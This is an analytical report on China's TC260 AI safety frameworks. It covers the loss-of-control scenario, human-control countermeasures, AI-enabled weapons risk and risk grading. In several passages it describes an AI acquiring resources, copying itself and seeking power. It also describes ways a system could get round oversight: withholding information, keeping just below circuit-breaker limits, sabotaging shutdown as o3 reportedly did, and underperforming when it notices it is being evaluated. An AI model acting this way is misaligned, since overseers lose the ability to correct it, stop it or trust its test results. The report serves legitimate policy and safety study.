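TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the Shanghai conference whose Action Plan had left out human control. By contrast, the drafters of Framework 2.0 kept the 2024 scenario in which AI contends with humans for control and gave it a new first step. They also added a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI. According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, they wrote in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" within a year. They were referring to reasoning models and to small, efficient open-source models that had made AI much easier to deploy.

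### How the scenario changed

The table sets the passages on loss of control in the two editions side by side.

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Class of risk | Ethical risk, within application risks | Derivative risk |
| Starting point | The fast development of AI | A sudden leap in intelligence |
| Next steps | AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks external power | The same |
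| Result | A contest with humans for control | The same |
| Principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Main measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, final human authority, circuit breakers, one-click control, value alignment |

The Chinese wording about AI competing with humanity for control did not change. TC260's English text of 1.0 uses "seize" and Jiang uses "vying with humanity for control" only because they translate it differently.

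Framework 2.0 adds that "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" cannot be ruled out. In the 2024 version, the danger grew out of steady progress, which people could presumably watch as it happened. Framework 2.0 uses much the same phrase for the past year's breakthroughs, so the warning may reflect the drafters' own surprise at them. A sudden leap would undermine any safeguard that depends on advance notice. A developer who tests a model in spring learns little about a far more capable one in summer, and a framework that TC260 revises once a year could not keep up either.

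After the leap, the system acquires outside resources on its own, which might be computing power, money or the passwords to other people's systems. It needs these before it can copy itself, because a copy of a large model cannot run without powerful hardware. The sequence is probably easiest to stop while the system is acquiring resources, since cloud companies and banks can check who is renting machines and moving money. Once the system has copied itself, its operators have to find every copy. The system then becomes self-aware, a step TC260 kept even though a system could resist people without self-awareness. Next it seeks "external power", a vague phrase that could cover influence over officials, companies or infrastructure, and finally it competes with people for control.

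Framework 2.0 also moves loss of control to a different class of risk. The 2024 version listed it last among the ethical risks, while 2.0 puts it among the derivative risks, along with job losses and strain on electricity and water. SESEC confirms that this class was new in 2.0, although Geopolitechs describes it as already part of 1.0. TC260 now at least treats loss of control as a danger to society as a whole, but still presents it as a consequence of using AI. It could also begin in a laboratory, before the system is deployed.

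### The new principle

Framework 2.0 adds a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), to the four in Framework 1.0. TC260 kept it under the same name in Framework 3.0.

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained its purpose in a commentary that Jiang quotes. He wrote that AI should evolve in a safe, reliable and controllable way, and that people must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, also refers to "human survival and development", so the phrase probably comes from the Framework itself. Human survival is a much larger stake than those named in the principles of 1.0, which were national security, the public interest and people's legal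 rights.

The two halves of the principle require different work. "Trusted application" concerns whether, for example, a hospital can rely on a diagnostic system to be accurate and to explain its results. A system that meets this standard can still be dangerous, because one that reliably pursues the wrong goal may do more harm than one that keeps breaking down. Companies that treat the principle as a single requirement may do the familiar work on trusted application and assume that it also prevents loss of control.

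Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Lab, called the new edition a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. This slightly overstates the change, since official texts had included calls for human control since 2021. In the new edition, TC260 went further by connecting human control to a particular danger and proposing ways to maintain that control.

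Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that TC260 also called for more consensus on tackling loss of control jointly. Consensus would help if an escaped system crossed borders, but it falls well short of an agreement on who does what.

### Would the countermeasures work?

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control as the combination of a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring. By that definition, removing any one of the three would prevent it. Of the five measures TC260 proposes, value alignment addresses the motive and the other four limit what a system can do. None is aimed mainly at evasion of monitoring.

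The appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", starts with human control. Sheehan and Singer quote its call for a "human control system" at "critical stages", so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

Control at critical stages is a remedy for AI systems that carry out important steps with nobody checking. For example, a power company might require an engineer to approve every change that an AI system makes to the grid. If the system resists, this works only if a technical barrier enforces the approval, such as a login that only the engineer can unlock, because the system can ignore a rule it has merely been told to follow. Someone also has to identify the critical stages beforehand, and the critical step in an escape could look routine, like installing software or renting a server.

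Giving a person final decision authority means that the person prevails in a disagreement with a machine and remains accountable for the outcome. This guards against a machine that may give bad advice or take decisions that belong to people. But a system that resists human control could get its way without overruling anyone, by withholding information or presenting a harmful plan as safe so that the person in charge approves it. Final authority offers little protection when that person's only source of information is the system itself.

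For "extreme situations", TC260 suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". An electrical circuit breaker trips automatically when the current passes a limit. A breaker for an AI system might trip when the system spends too much money or contacts too many other computers within a minute. This suits failures that are fast and measurable, such as an agent stuck in a loop that places thousands of orders, because a breaker can react much faster than a human supervisor. It could even stop a system that resists, provided that the system can't alter the breaker or learn its limits and stay just below them.

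One-click control depends on a person noticing the problem and being willing to act. Switching off a system that runs a port or a payment network is expensive, so an operator who is unsure may wait. The control also has to work, and OpenAI's o3 has sabotaged its own shutdown in tests. An external switch that cuts the power or the network connection would be harder to sabotage than a command the model can interfere with, but it would not stop copies running elsewhere.

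Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Circuit breakers and stop buttons are well suited to deviation and may contain some cases of bounded loss of control. TC260's scenario, in which AI copies itself and competes with humans for power, looks more like strict loss of control.

Value alignment, which Jiang says the appendix requires alongside ultimate human control, is the only one of the five measures that could remove a system's disposition to resist. It assumes that developers can give a model the values they intend. But developers train a model and then observe its behavior; they cannot simply type in a goal or look up which one the model has learned. A model that behaves well in tests may have learned its developers' values, or it may have learned what testers like to see. In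 the second case, the developers may not find out until they need the other four measures.

The term is also ambiguous in China, where companies have had to ensure since 2023 that generated content upholds Core Socialist Values. A model could fully meet this requirement and still resist being switched off.

Used together, the measures are better than this suggests. A circuit breaker that the system cannot reach could limit the damage if alignment failed, and technical barriers at critical stages would give people more time to notice the failure. But most of the measures, including circuit breakers and one-click control, take effect after a dangerous system exists. That makes them like fire escapes in the comparison Zhang and colleagues draw between emergency preparedness and fire safety. They are more interested in building codes, which prevent fires.

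For prevention, they propose "frontier safety policies", in which a developer would decide in advance which dangerous capabilities to test for, how much capability is too much, and which safeguards to add when a model reaches that point. This would fill a gap, because an emergency switch gives a developer no reason to delay training or releasing a model. They admit that such policies may work less well against threats nobody foresaw, which is a problem because the loss-of-control scenario begins with an unexpected leap. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models partly addresses this. According to Zhang and colleagues, it asks developers to define at least one level of risk for capabilities that no current model has, and to estimate when their own models might go beyond the highest level, so that the authorities can plan.

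### Hong Yanqing on existential risk

In a Chinese-language explainer that Sheehan and Singer translate, Hong called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in 2.0. Hong wrote that it had brought AI's "existential risks" into "policy considerations", citing the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour as examples.

TC260 had already raised the dangers in both examples in 2024. Hong's reading is more convincing as a claim that the takeover scenario became more prominent. In 2024 the scenario was one line at the end of a list, with a single technical measure matched to it. The 2025 framework addressed it in a principle and part of an appendix.

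Other evidence supports this reading. Jiang notes that the CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website, including the statement that the Framework aims to protect the long-term survival of humanity, so the regulator was evidently comfortable with that interpretation. The top leadership had also shown interest. At the Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to Zhang and colleagues. Hong uses the same three adjectives to describe the new principle's purpose. The State Council had already used all three in 2017, so the shared wording does not establish that TC260 was carrying out Xi's instruction.

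The phrase "policy considerations" also commits officials to little, since they can consider a risk and decide that others matter more. Concordia AI reported that two months later, CAICT gave AI's escape from human control medium-low priority. Sheehan and Singer expect control over politically sensitive content to remain the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. They see the attention to weapons and loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale risks that may emerge. That reading seems about right. A Chinese standards committee could now plan openly for existential risk, but that did not commit anyone to act on it.

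### Diplomacy or a domestic roadmap?

The weight these passages deserve depends partly on TC260's intended audience. Sheehan and Singer argue that if the Framework is mainly for foreigners, people should read it as part of China's AI diplomacy. If it is mainly for a domestic audience, it is more likely to show what Chinese experts really think and what regulators will do next.

They give three reasons for the diplomatic reading. According to Framework 2.0, TC260 wrote the first edition to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments. Both editions came with an official English translation. A few passages also call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new threats. Geopolitechs adds that 2.0 names the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS as forums for developing global rules. At the launch, a CNCERT official also spoke of advancing cooperation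 through multilateral bodies.

None of this is strong evidence. A translation is easy to produce and also has readers inside China, including foreign companies that have to follow Chinese standards. SESEC, which works for Europe's standards bodies, points its readers to the English half. The link to the Initiative may be partly a formality, since citing a text announced by Xi protects a technical committee politically. Xinhua repeated the link in its notice on Framework 3.0, which TC260 again launched at a domestic event.

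Press coverage varies with its audience, so it is not much help. Lin, writing in English, presented 2.0 as a signal of China's commitment to multilateral cooperation. A year later, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) interviewed the legal scholar Wen Yuheng about 3.0 for Chinese viewers. Wen said that the Framework is not mandatory but regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies.

Sheehan and Singer emphasise the launch as evidence that the framework was aimed at a domestic audience. The CAC chose its annual Cybersecurity Week over the UN General Assembly, which met the following week. China instead used the UN meetings to present an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" that encourages countries to spread AI through their economies. This argument is good but not decisive, because TC260 also launched the first edition at Cybersecurity Week, and a standards committee would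 be unlikely to present its work at the General Assembly in any case. The choice of event may have more to do with who issued the document than with whom they hoped to reach.

The makeup of the drafting coalition supports the same reading, since companies such as Alibaba and Huawei would have to apply any resulting standards. But it does not settle the question on its own, because a similar mix of companies and institutes contributed to the World Internet Conference report later that year, which was written for an international audience.

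Sheehan and Singer's other main argument is that the first Framework had already led to domestic standards. Their example, the labelling of AI-generated content, is weak because the duty to label came from older rules. The grading of risks is a better example. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI, one of the new edition's main additions. In the same month it issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, these sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic real-time monitoring. The guidelines fit the domestic reading, but Framework 2.0 did not prompt them, since TC260 had published a draft in December 2024.

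The framework's text is the best evidence that it is meant for domestic use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 safety measures across an AI system's life cycle, such as returning to an earlier version during development, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keeping logs during operation. A Chinese company's compliance department could start on these measures right away, while foreign diplomats would have little use for them.

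Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is mainly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy, and that abroad it lets China lead by example without laying the groundwork for any particular agreement. They are probably right about the document as a whole, but their reading may not hold for every passage. The grading standard and the emergency guidelines show that TC260 meant to use parts of the Framework at home, but not that anyone intended to build a circuit breaker for a system that resists human control. The call for joint action against loss of control would suit a diplomatic text as well as a domestic roadmap.

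Some of the language on human control carried over into later domestic work. In May 2026, TC260 published a guideline for organisations and individuals that develop, provide or use AI applications. China Daily quotes its requirement that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans", with mechanisms for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages. This closely follows the 2025 appendix. TC260 describes the guideline as a "principle-based and reference technical document", so companies can decide which stages are key.

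## Misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction in official texts, 2021 to 2026

Hong Yanqing's first example of the existential risks in Framework 2.0 was the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, ahead of uncontrollable AI. China had binding rules against biological weapons long before its officials wrote about this use of AI. Those rules cover laboratories, materials and people, while the later AI texts cover the information a model contains and who can query it.

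### Biosecurity rules from before ChatGPT

The Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, covers epidemics, laboratories, genetic resources, biotechnology, bioterrorism and biological weapons. Some of its duties apply regardless of how an experiment was designed, so they would also cover work that AI had helped to design. Only organisations may carry out high-risk and medium-risk biotechnology research, and they must get approval or file with the authorities. Individuals may not buy or hold the equipment and biological agents on a control list.

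These rules would hinder a terrorist who had obtained a plan from a chatbot but still needed materials and somewhere to work. They would not stop the chatbot from providing the plan. The law also bans biological weapons and helping others acquire them. A prosecutor might use that ban against an AI company that knowingly helped a customer. It would be much harder to prosecute a company that released a general-purpose model without knowing what it could do, and the law does not require developers to find out.

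Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, are the obvious place to stop an AI-assisted bioweapons plot. They can screen orders by checking whether the DNA matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The Biosecurity Law does not explicitly require this screening. Its controls on listed agents may cover some orders, but a duty to check every order would have to come from more detailed rules or standards.

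The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, also from 2021, are a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, with no penalty for ignoring it. Tianjin University developed them with Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The guidelines ask scientists to consider possible misuse when they plan and publish their research. A biologist who wanted to publish an AI model trained on pathogen data could reasonably apply them, but they are meant for life scientists, not chatbot companies.

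China is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no system to verify compliance. China has long called for a legally binding verification system. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, connects the lack of verification to AI in an essay that Concordia AI summarised. Xiao warns that AI can make it easier to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials, especially once a model's safeguards have been removed, and that no binding treaty addresses this problem. Xiao proposes more cooperation through the UN.

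Concordia AI sees possible common ground with Washington here, since President Trump and a senior State Department official both spoke in 2025 in favour of using AI to verify compliance with the convention. But verification would mostly help against governments with secret weapons programmes. The Chinese AI texts focus more on the threat from individuals and terrorist groups, which a treaty between states constrains only indirectly.

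### How the AI texts describe the threat

The main texts since 2024 differ in which weapons they connect with AI and in what they propose.

| Text | Weapons connected with AI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| TC260-003, February 2024 | Biological and chemical | Companies should pay attention to the risk |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles | Exclude sensitive training data, limit services, trace end use |
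| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | The same | Measures include excluding sensitive training data |
| World Internet Conference report, November 2025 | The same | Countries jointly restrict the use of AI in these fields |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Chemical only | International cooperation |

In Framework 1.0, TC260 listed weapons of mass destruction under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", a term from export control for things with both peaceful and harmful uses. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" these weapons. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so it would gain less from a chatbot than an amateur would. The same entry covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws.

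A year later, the drafters of Framework 2.0 explained where the help would come from. Their heading was "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in Sheehan and Singer's translation. The passage, which Jiang quotes and summarises, has three steps:

1. Developers often train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge related to these weapons.
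2. Some systems also use retrieval, which means that they look up documents when someone asks a question and use them in the answer. This gives the system access to material it never learned in training.
3. Without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to gain the relevant know-how, and even to make and use such weapons.

The text added that this would undermine existing control regimes and increase the danger to peace in every region. It did not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. Arms control relies heavily on export licences for materials, equipment and technology that have to be shipped, and officials have no shipment to inspect when a model answers questions online.

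"Loss of control" here has the unusual meaning of losing control over weapons knowledge, while the AI does exactly what its user wants. This threat is less speculative than AI competing with humans for power, because it requires no self-awareness or sudden leap in intelligence. A capable model, a determined user and weak safeguards would be enough.

Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. "Inevitably" is slightly stronger than Jiang's wording, in which the training data "may include" such knowledge. The difference affects the remedy, because removing weapons knowledge from the data is workable only if developers can train a good model without it.

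According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, leading AI developers and the risk teams at British and American government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible possibility. TC260's Framework 1.0 describes a similar scenario but cites no tests or incidents to show how much a model can help an attacker.

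### The arms control white paper

The State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. It represents the central government's position, so it carries more political weight than a technical document from TC260, but it covers this subject more narrowly.

The white paper describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". It mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. Concordia AI believes this is the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight this combination.

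The white paper's sections on biological issues, nuclear issues and cyberspace do not mention dangers from AI. On proliferation, it calls for reducing AI-related risks and for global governance based on consensus, in a passage mainly about military uses.

The white paper leaves out biological risk, although TC260 had named biological weapons two months earlier and Concordia AI notes that other Chinese government bodies had also raised biological and nuclear risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to China's role in the chemical weapons workshop. That seems more likely than a judgement that chemical weapons are the only danger, since white papers of this kind are partly lists of diplomatic achievements. Still, the white paper does not contain the government's most authoritative statement on AI and biological weapons.

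The World Internet Conference report, published the same month, was much more direct. However, Concordia AI notes that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety, and concludes that experts, not yet political leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risk.

### Official and state-linked statements in 2026

In March 2026 Tsinghua's security studies centre (CISS) published a collection of essays, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Non-state actors' misuse of AI and its impact on international security"). It grew out of talks in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. According to the introduction, misuse of frontier AI by terrorist organisations or transnational criminal groups could seriously threaten international peace and security. One essay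 is about terrorists' misuse of highly capable language models, and another is about whether China and the United States can contain the risk together.

China and the United States can discuss terrorists' use of AI to get weapons of mass destruction more easily than most other AI topics, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons and neither has to admit to a programme of its own. The essays are academic work and do not commit the Chinese government to anything, but they show that Chinese experts were discussing the topic with Americans before the two governments agreed to an official dialogue.

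The government's own public answer was much vaguer. On 15 September 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons, after the heads of American AI companies had called for slower development of frontier technology. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China takes "all kinds of inherent and derivative risks" from AI very seriously and is working to prevent misuse, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). Guo referred to Framework 3.0, which TC260 had released the day before, and said that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem on their own. He did not mention biological weapons or assess how likely the danger was.

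Guo's answer also left out application risks, the class where Framework 1.0 put help with weapons. The omission was probably just loose wording, since CAICT's 2024 report also used only the two classes Guo named.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 promises timely action against risks that endanger "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), national security or the public interest. It also says that knowledge and sensitive information from training data remain hidden in a model's parameters, and that people can extract them through leading questions or attacks if the safeguards are poor or the model has not "forgotten" them. This passage is about leaks of data and personal information, but similar methods could also extract weapons knowledge.

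### Removing weapons knowledge from the training data

TC260's most specific remedy is to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. Framework 1.0 includes this remedy, and Sheehan and Singer also quote it from Framework 2.0.

The table at the end of Framework 1.0 matches this measure with poor or poisoned training data and with data leaks, but not with the weapons risk. For that risk it lists only two other measures, limits on services and the tracing of end use. This may simply be careless drafting, because the table also lists the tracing of weapons-related uses as a measure against accidents in finance and transport, where it would hardly help. A company that worked through the table risk by risk could miss the one weapons measure that applies before a model exists.

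Removing the data has a big advantage over other safeguards. An attacker cannot trick a model into revealing something it never learned, and switching off the model's safeguards does not give it that knowledge.

Deciding what to remove is difficult. Framework 2.0 describes the knowledge as foundational, which suggests that much of it is ordinary science. Doctors need to know how pathogens cause disease, and chemical engineers need to know which substances are toxic. A narrow filter would leave most of this in place, and a capable model might work out some of what was missing. Removing more would make the model worse at medicine and chemistry, a serious drawback for a government that wants AI to speed up research. Framework 1.0 does not define "sensitive data" or say who should draw up a list. Publishing a detailed list would itself be risky, because terrorists could use it to learn what to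 look for.

Excluding dangerous material from training data does not stop a model from retrieving it through a search engine or a library of scientific papers. TC260 identified this danger in 2025. Addressing it would also require controlling which documents the system can look up.

### Filtering answers and restricting users

Framework 1.0 also tells companies to limit their services to what users need, remove functions that people might abuse, and not offer anything beyond a preset scope. This suits a specialised product such as a bank's chatbot, which can block questions about pathogens without becoming less useful to customers. A general assistant is supposed to answer questions about almost anything, so its preset scope excludes very little.

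The company behind a general assistant therefore has to judge individual requests and answers. Unlike cleaning the training data, filtering answers can also catch dangerous material that the system has just looked up. But students and terrorists can ask the same question, and a filter has only the wording to distinguish them. In Framework 3.0, TC260 criticizes the safety mechanisms of closed models, which only their developers control, as poor at telling one situation from another and difficult for outsiders to check. It also warns that attackers can bypass these mechanisms by inserting malicious instructions into the model's input.

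The third remedy is to trace what people use AI systems for, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. Framework 1.0 adds "end-use management", which would place extra requirements on specific users and situations. This resembles export control, in which a seller asks what the buyer intends to do with a sensitive machine. TC260 also recommends contracts that let a company end its service early if it finds misuse.

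This could work well for a specialised biological design tool with a few hundred customers, most of them universities and drug companies. The provider could check who they are and what they are working on. It would be much harder for a chatbot with millions of users, some of whom will lie. A careful user could also divide a project into harmless-looking questions and put them to several companies, none of which would see the whole. Tracing would still help investigators after a suspicious request, and the chance of being identified would probably deter some people.

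### The problem of open-weight models

Filters and user checks depend on a company running the model, so they do not work for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, notes that nobody can contain these models after release and that others can retrain them to get around their safeguards. Retraining can also restore dangerous knowledge that the developer left out of the training data, so leaving it out offers only partial protection, although a terrorist must then find the missing material and know what to do with it.

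This matters a great deal for China because its developers have released many open models. In Framework 1.0, TC260 called for making AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. It also asked companies that supply models abroad to follow export controls, but did not explain how the two fit together when a developer posts a model on a website accessible from other countries.

The later editions discuss the risks more openly. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models. The framework warns that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models" from such models. Sheehan and Singer were right to find the proposed remedy unsatisfying, because TC260 only asked for better assessment of how security flaws spread from base models to the products built on them. That does not cover a terrorist who retrains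 a model, since the model may have worked exactly as its developer intended before then.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer can't update or repair every copy. If testers discover a dangerous ability after release, the developer of a closed model can quickly add a filter, while the developer of an open model can publish a safer version but can't stop people from using the old one.

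Framework 3.0 also sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models, according to CCTV News. Responsible companies will probably follow these voluntary guidelines, but they do little to stop a terrorist who is already planning to break serious laws.

### Thresholds and tests before release

TC260 did not put a figure on Framework 1.0's threshold for registering AI systems. A figure would only partly solve the weapons problem, because a small specialised model could be dangerous in biology but useless at most other things. None of the three grading factors in Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 (setting, intelligence and scale of use) directly measures how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Scale of use is a particularly poor guide, since one user could be enough to make a weapon with a model's help.

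A useful threshold would describe a test result. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards if untrained people did much better on harmless but related laboratory problems with the model's help than without it. Framework 1.0 has no such threshold, and its testing advice for developers specifies no test for CBRN risks.

Neither the binding 2023 measures on generative AI nor the national standard developed from TC260-003 calls for such a test before release. The Frameworks are voluntary, so they could only recommend one.

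Officials have described a stronger testing system, though not one specific to weapons. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that Framework 3.0 combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and that testers would change their methods as the technology develops. Outside checks would be an improvement, because a company that has invested heavily in a model has a reason to judge it safe.

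But Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the same broadcaster that routine professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking, along with testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. The centre helped to draft Framework 3.0.

Any test of a model's weapons capabilities would also have to account for models that hide what they can do. Framework 3.0 reports that some models have deliberately performed worse after noticing that they were being evaluated. If a developer releases a model because of a misleadingly low score, continued monitoring might reveal the mistake when the model is closed, but the developer cannot take back an open model.

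## Classifying and grading AI risk in frameworks, standards and draft law, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, most Chinese policy texts on AI have called for "classified and graded" management (分类分级), so that the strictest measures apply only to the worst risks. The foreign ministry used the phrase in the Global AI Governance Initiative without defining any grades. TC260 named five grades in September 2025 and published a draft national standard for assigning them in July 2026.

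### Graded protection before AI

The practice of grading risk comes from cybersecurity. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, anyone who runs a network in China has to follow a graded protection system (等级保护) with five levels. The operator works out how much damage would follow if someone broke into the system or disabled it. Limited harm to a few people or companies means level 1. Serious harm to public order, or some harm to national security, means level 3, and level 5 is for exceptionally serious harm to national security. If the information in a system and the service it provides would be graded differently, the higher level applies.

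The Data Security Law of 2021 extended the idea to data, which officials rank by importance and by the harm a leak or theft would do. Lawmakers still use the same approach in other fields. In August 2026 they reviewed a banking bill that would introduce "classified and tiered supervision" of banks, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

Grading appeals to AI regulators partly because they have more systems to supervise than they can examine closely. China Briefing, a business publication, counts more than 700 generative AI models registered with the CAC by the end of 2025 and over 6,000 algorithm filings in total.

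Chinese authors also see grading as a way to avoid choosing between strict and loose regulation. In *迈向敏捷治理*, an article on AI in schools, Guo Xiujing and Feng Hongrong (2026) argue that rules that come too early or go too far can stifle a technology, while late or weak ones leave risks that are hard to control. They propose different risk thresholds and entry requirements for different uses, so that a school could adopt a harmless tool quickly and wait for more evidence on a riskier one.

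The older systems are an imperfect model for AI, though. A network's level depends on what it does and who relies on it, and neither usually changes quickly. But a single update can make an AI system much more capable, and its users may find purposes for it that nobody planned. Graded protection also deals mainly with attacks and breakdowns, whereas an AI system can do harm when it is working normally and nobody has attacked it.

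*人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024), a law journal article comparing China with the European Union, found that China had begun to form a concept of graded AI governance but had no specific rules. It recommended a dedicated AI law with duties and liability proportionate to each grade.

### The scholars' drafts

A team of legal scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a model AI law in 2023. It proposed a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit, with lighter requirements for anything not on the list. Another group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft law in 2024 with special duties for "critical AI" (关键人工智能).

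These schemes are simpler than TC260's five grades because each draws one main line between systems that need special treatment and those that do not. If the line were clear, a company would know fairly quickly which side its system was on.

Under the model law, how a very capable general-purpose model is treated would depend on the negative list. If officials put such models on the list, developers would first need a government permit, which is a much stronger control than anything in the Frameworks. If officials listed only particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, a general-purpose model could avoid the permit until someone built a product for one of those uses with it. Officials would also have to keep the list up to date, and they would have to recognise a new danger before they could add it.

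The key question in the 2024 draft is what makes AI critical. Chinese cybersecurity law already uses the word for "critical information infrastructure", such as power and finance networks, based on the importance of the services they provide. A similar definition would cover AI that runs a power grid but could miss a more dangerous model in a laboratory. Covering that model requires a criterion based on the model itself, such as its abilities or the computing power used to develop it.

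Neither draft has official standing, but they show that Chinese lawyers have considered permits and special duties, which a voluntary framework cannot provide.

### Where the national AI law stands

China still had no national AI law in early December 2026. According to China Briefing, the government had dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules. Two new plans put the subject back on the agenda on 11 May 2026.

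In its plan, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms, supply chains and important uses. The National People's Congress Standing Committee was more cautious, telling the bodies concerned to do research and drafting, with review to follow "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both plans in an interview with Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who explains that the Standing Committee listed the AI project only as a preparatory item.

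The National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, then repeated the promise twice. On 31 July its spokesperson said it would speed up work on the "AI Law", as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. After another commission press conference on 3 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would accelerate "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation but had no dedicated national law yet.

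Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session at which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. It also ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). No AI law was among the measures reported. China ratified the agreement less than four months after signing it, while its own AI law was still pending.

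Chinese bills normally go through three readings, months apart, so even an AI bill introduced at the end of 2026 would probably not pass until well into 2027. It is uncertain how far the law would address catastrophic risk. The official phrase "healthy development", and the economic planner's prominent role in the announcement, suggest a law that promotes the industry as well as restraining it.

### The grades in Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0

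Without a law, most of the proposals for grading have come from TC260. In Framework 1.0, it suggested grading AI systems and registering those above a certain level of ability. In Framework 2.0, it began to grade risks, as SESEC points out. The same model can then have a low grade in one setting and a high grade in another, which makes sense for a general-purpose model that can draft menus or control machinery. But nobody can grade a model this way without knowing how people will use it.

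Framework 2.0 has an appendix on grading, and TC260 kept one in Framework 3.0 under the title "The grading principles for AI safety risks". The approach uses three factors:

- **The application scenario** is where the system works and what depends on it. A mistake in a hospital usually matters more than the same mistake in a video game.
- **The level of intelligence** concerns how capable the system is. A more capable system can do more without help, and its operators may find it harder to predict.
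- **The scale of application** is how widely people use it. A fault in a popular system can harm many people at once.

SESEC translates the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The top four closely resemble the categories that China's emergency law uses for disasters and accidents, which run from "general" to "especially major", so officials who handle floods and industrial accidents would find the scale familiar. Unlike accident grades, which describe damage that has already happened, the AI grades have to describe damage that may never happen.

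The governing principle in TC260's Framework 3.0 is to grade risks by "dimensions such as" (等维度) scenario, intelligence and scale, then match measures to the grade. The principle gives no weights for these dimensions, and "such as" leaves room for others. A very capable system with few users could therefore rank above or below a simple system with millions, depending on who does the grading.

Sheehan and Singer call the system in 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260's drafters want sectoral regulators to adapt it to their own fields. This is sensible, since a health regulator knows more about medical errors than a cybersecurity committee does, but it works less well for general-purpose models, which belong to no particular sector.

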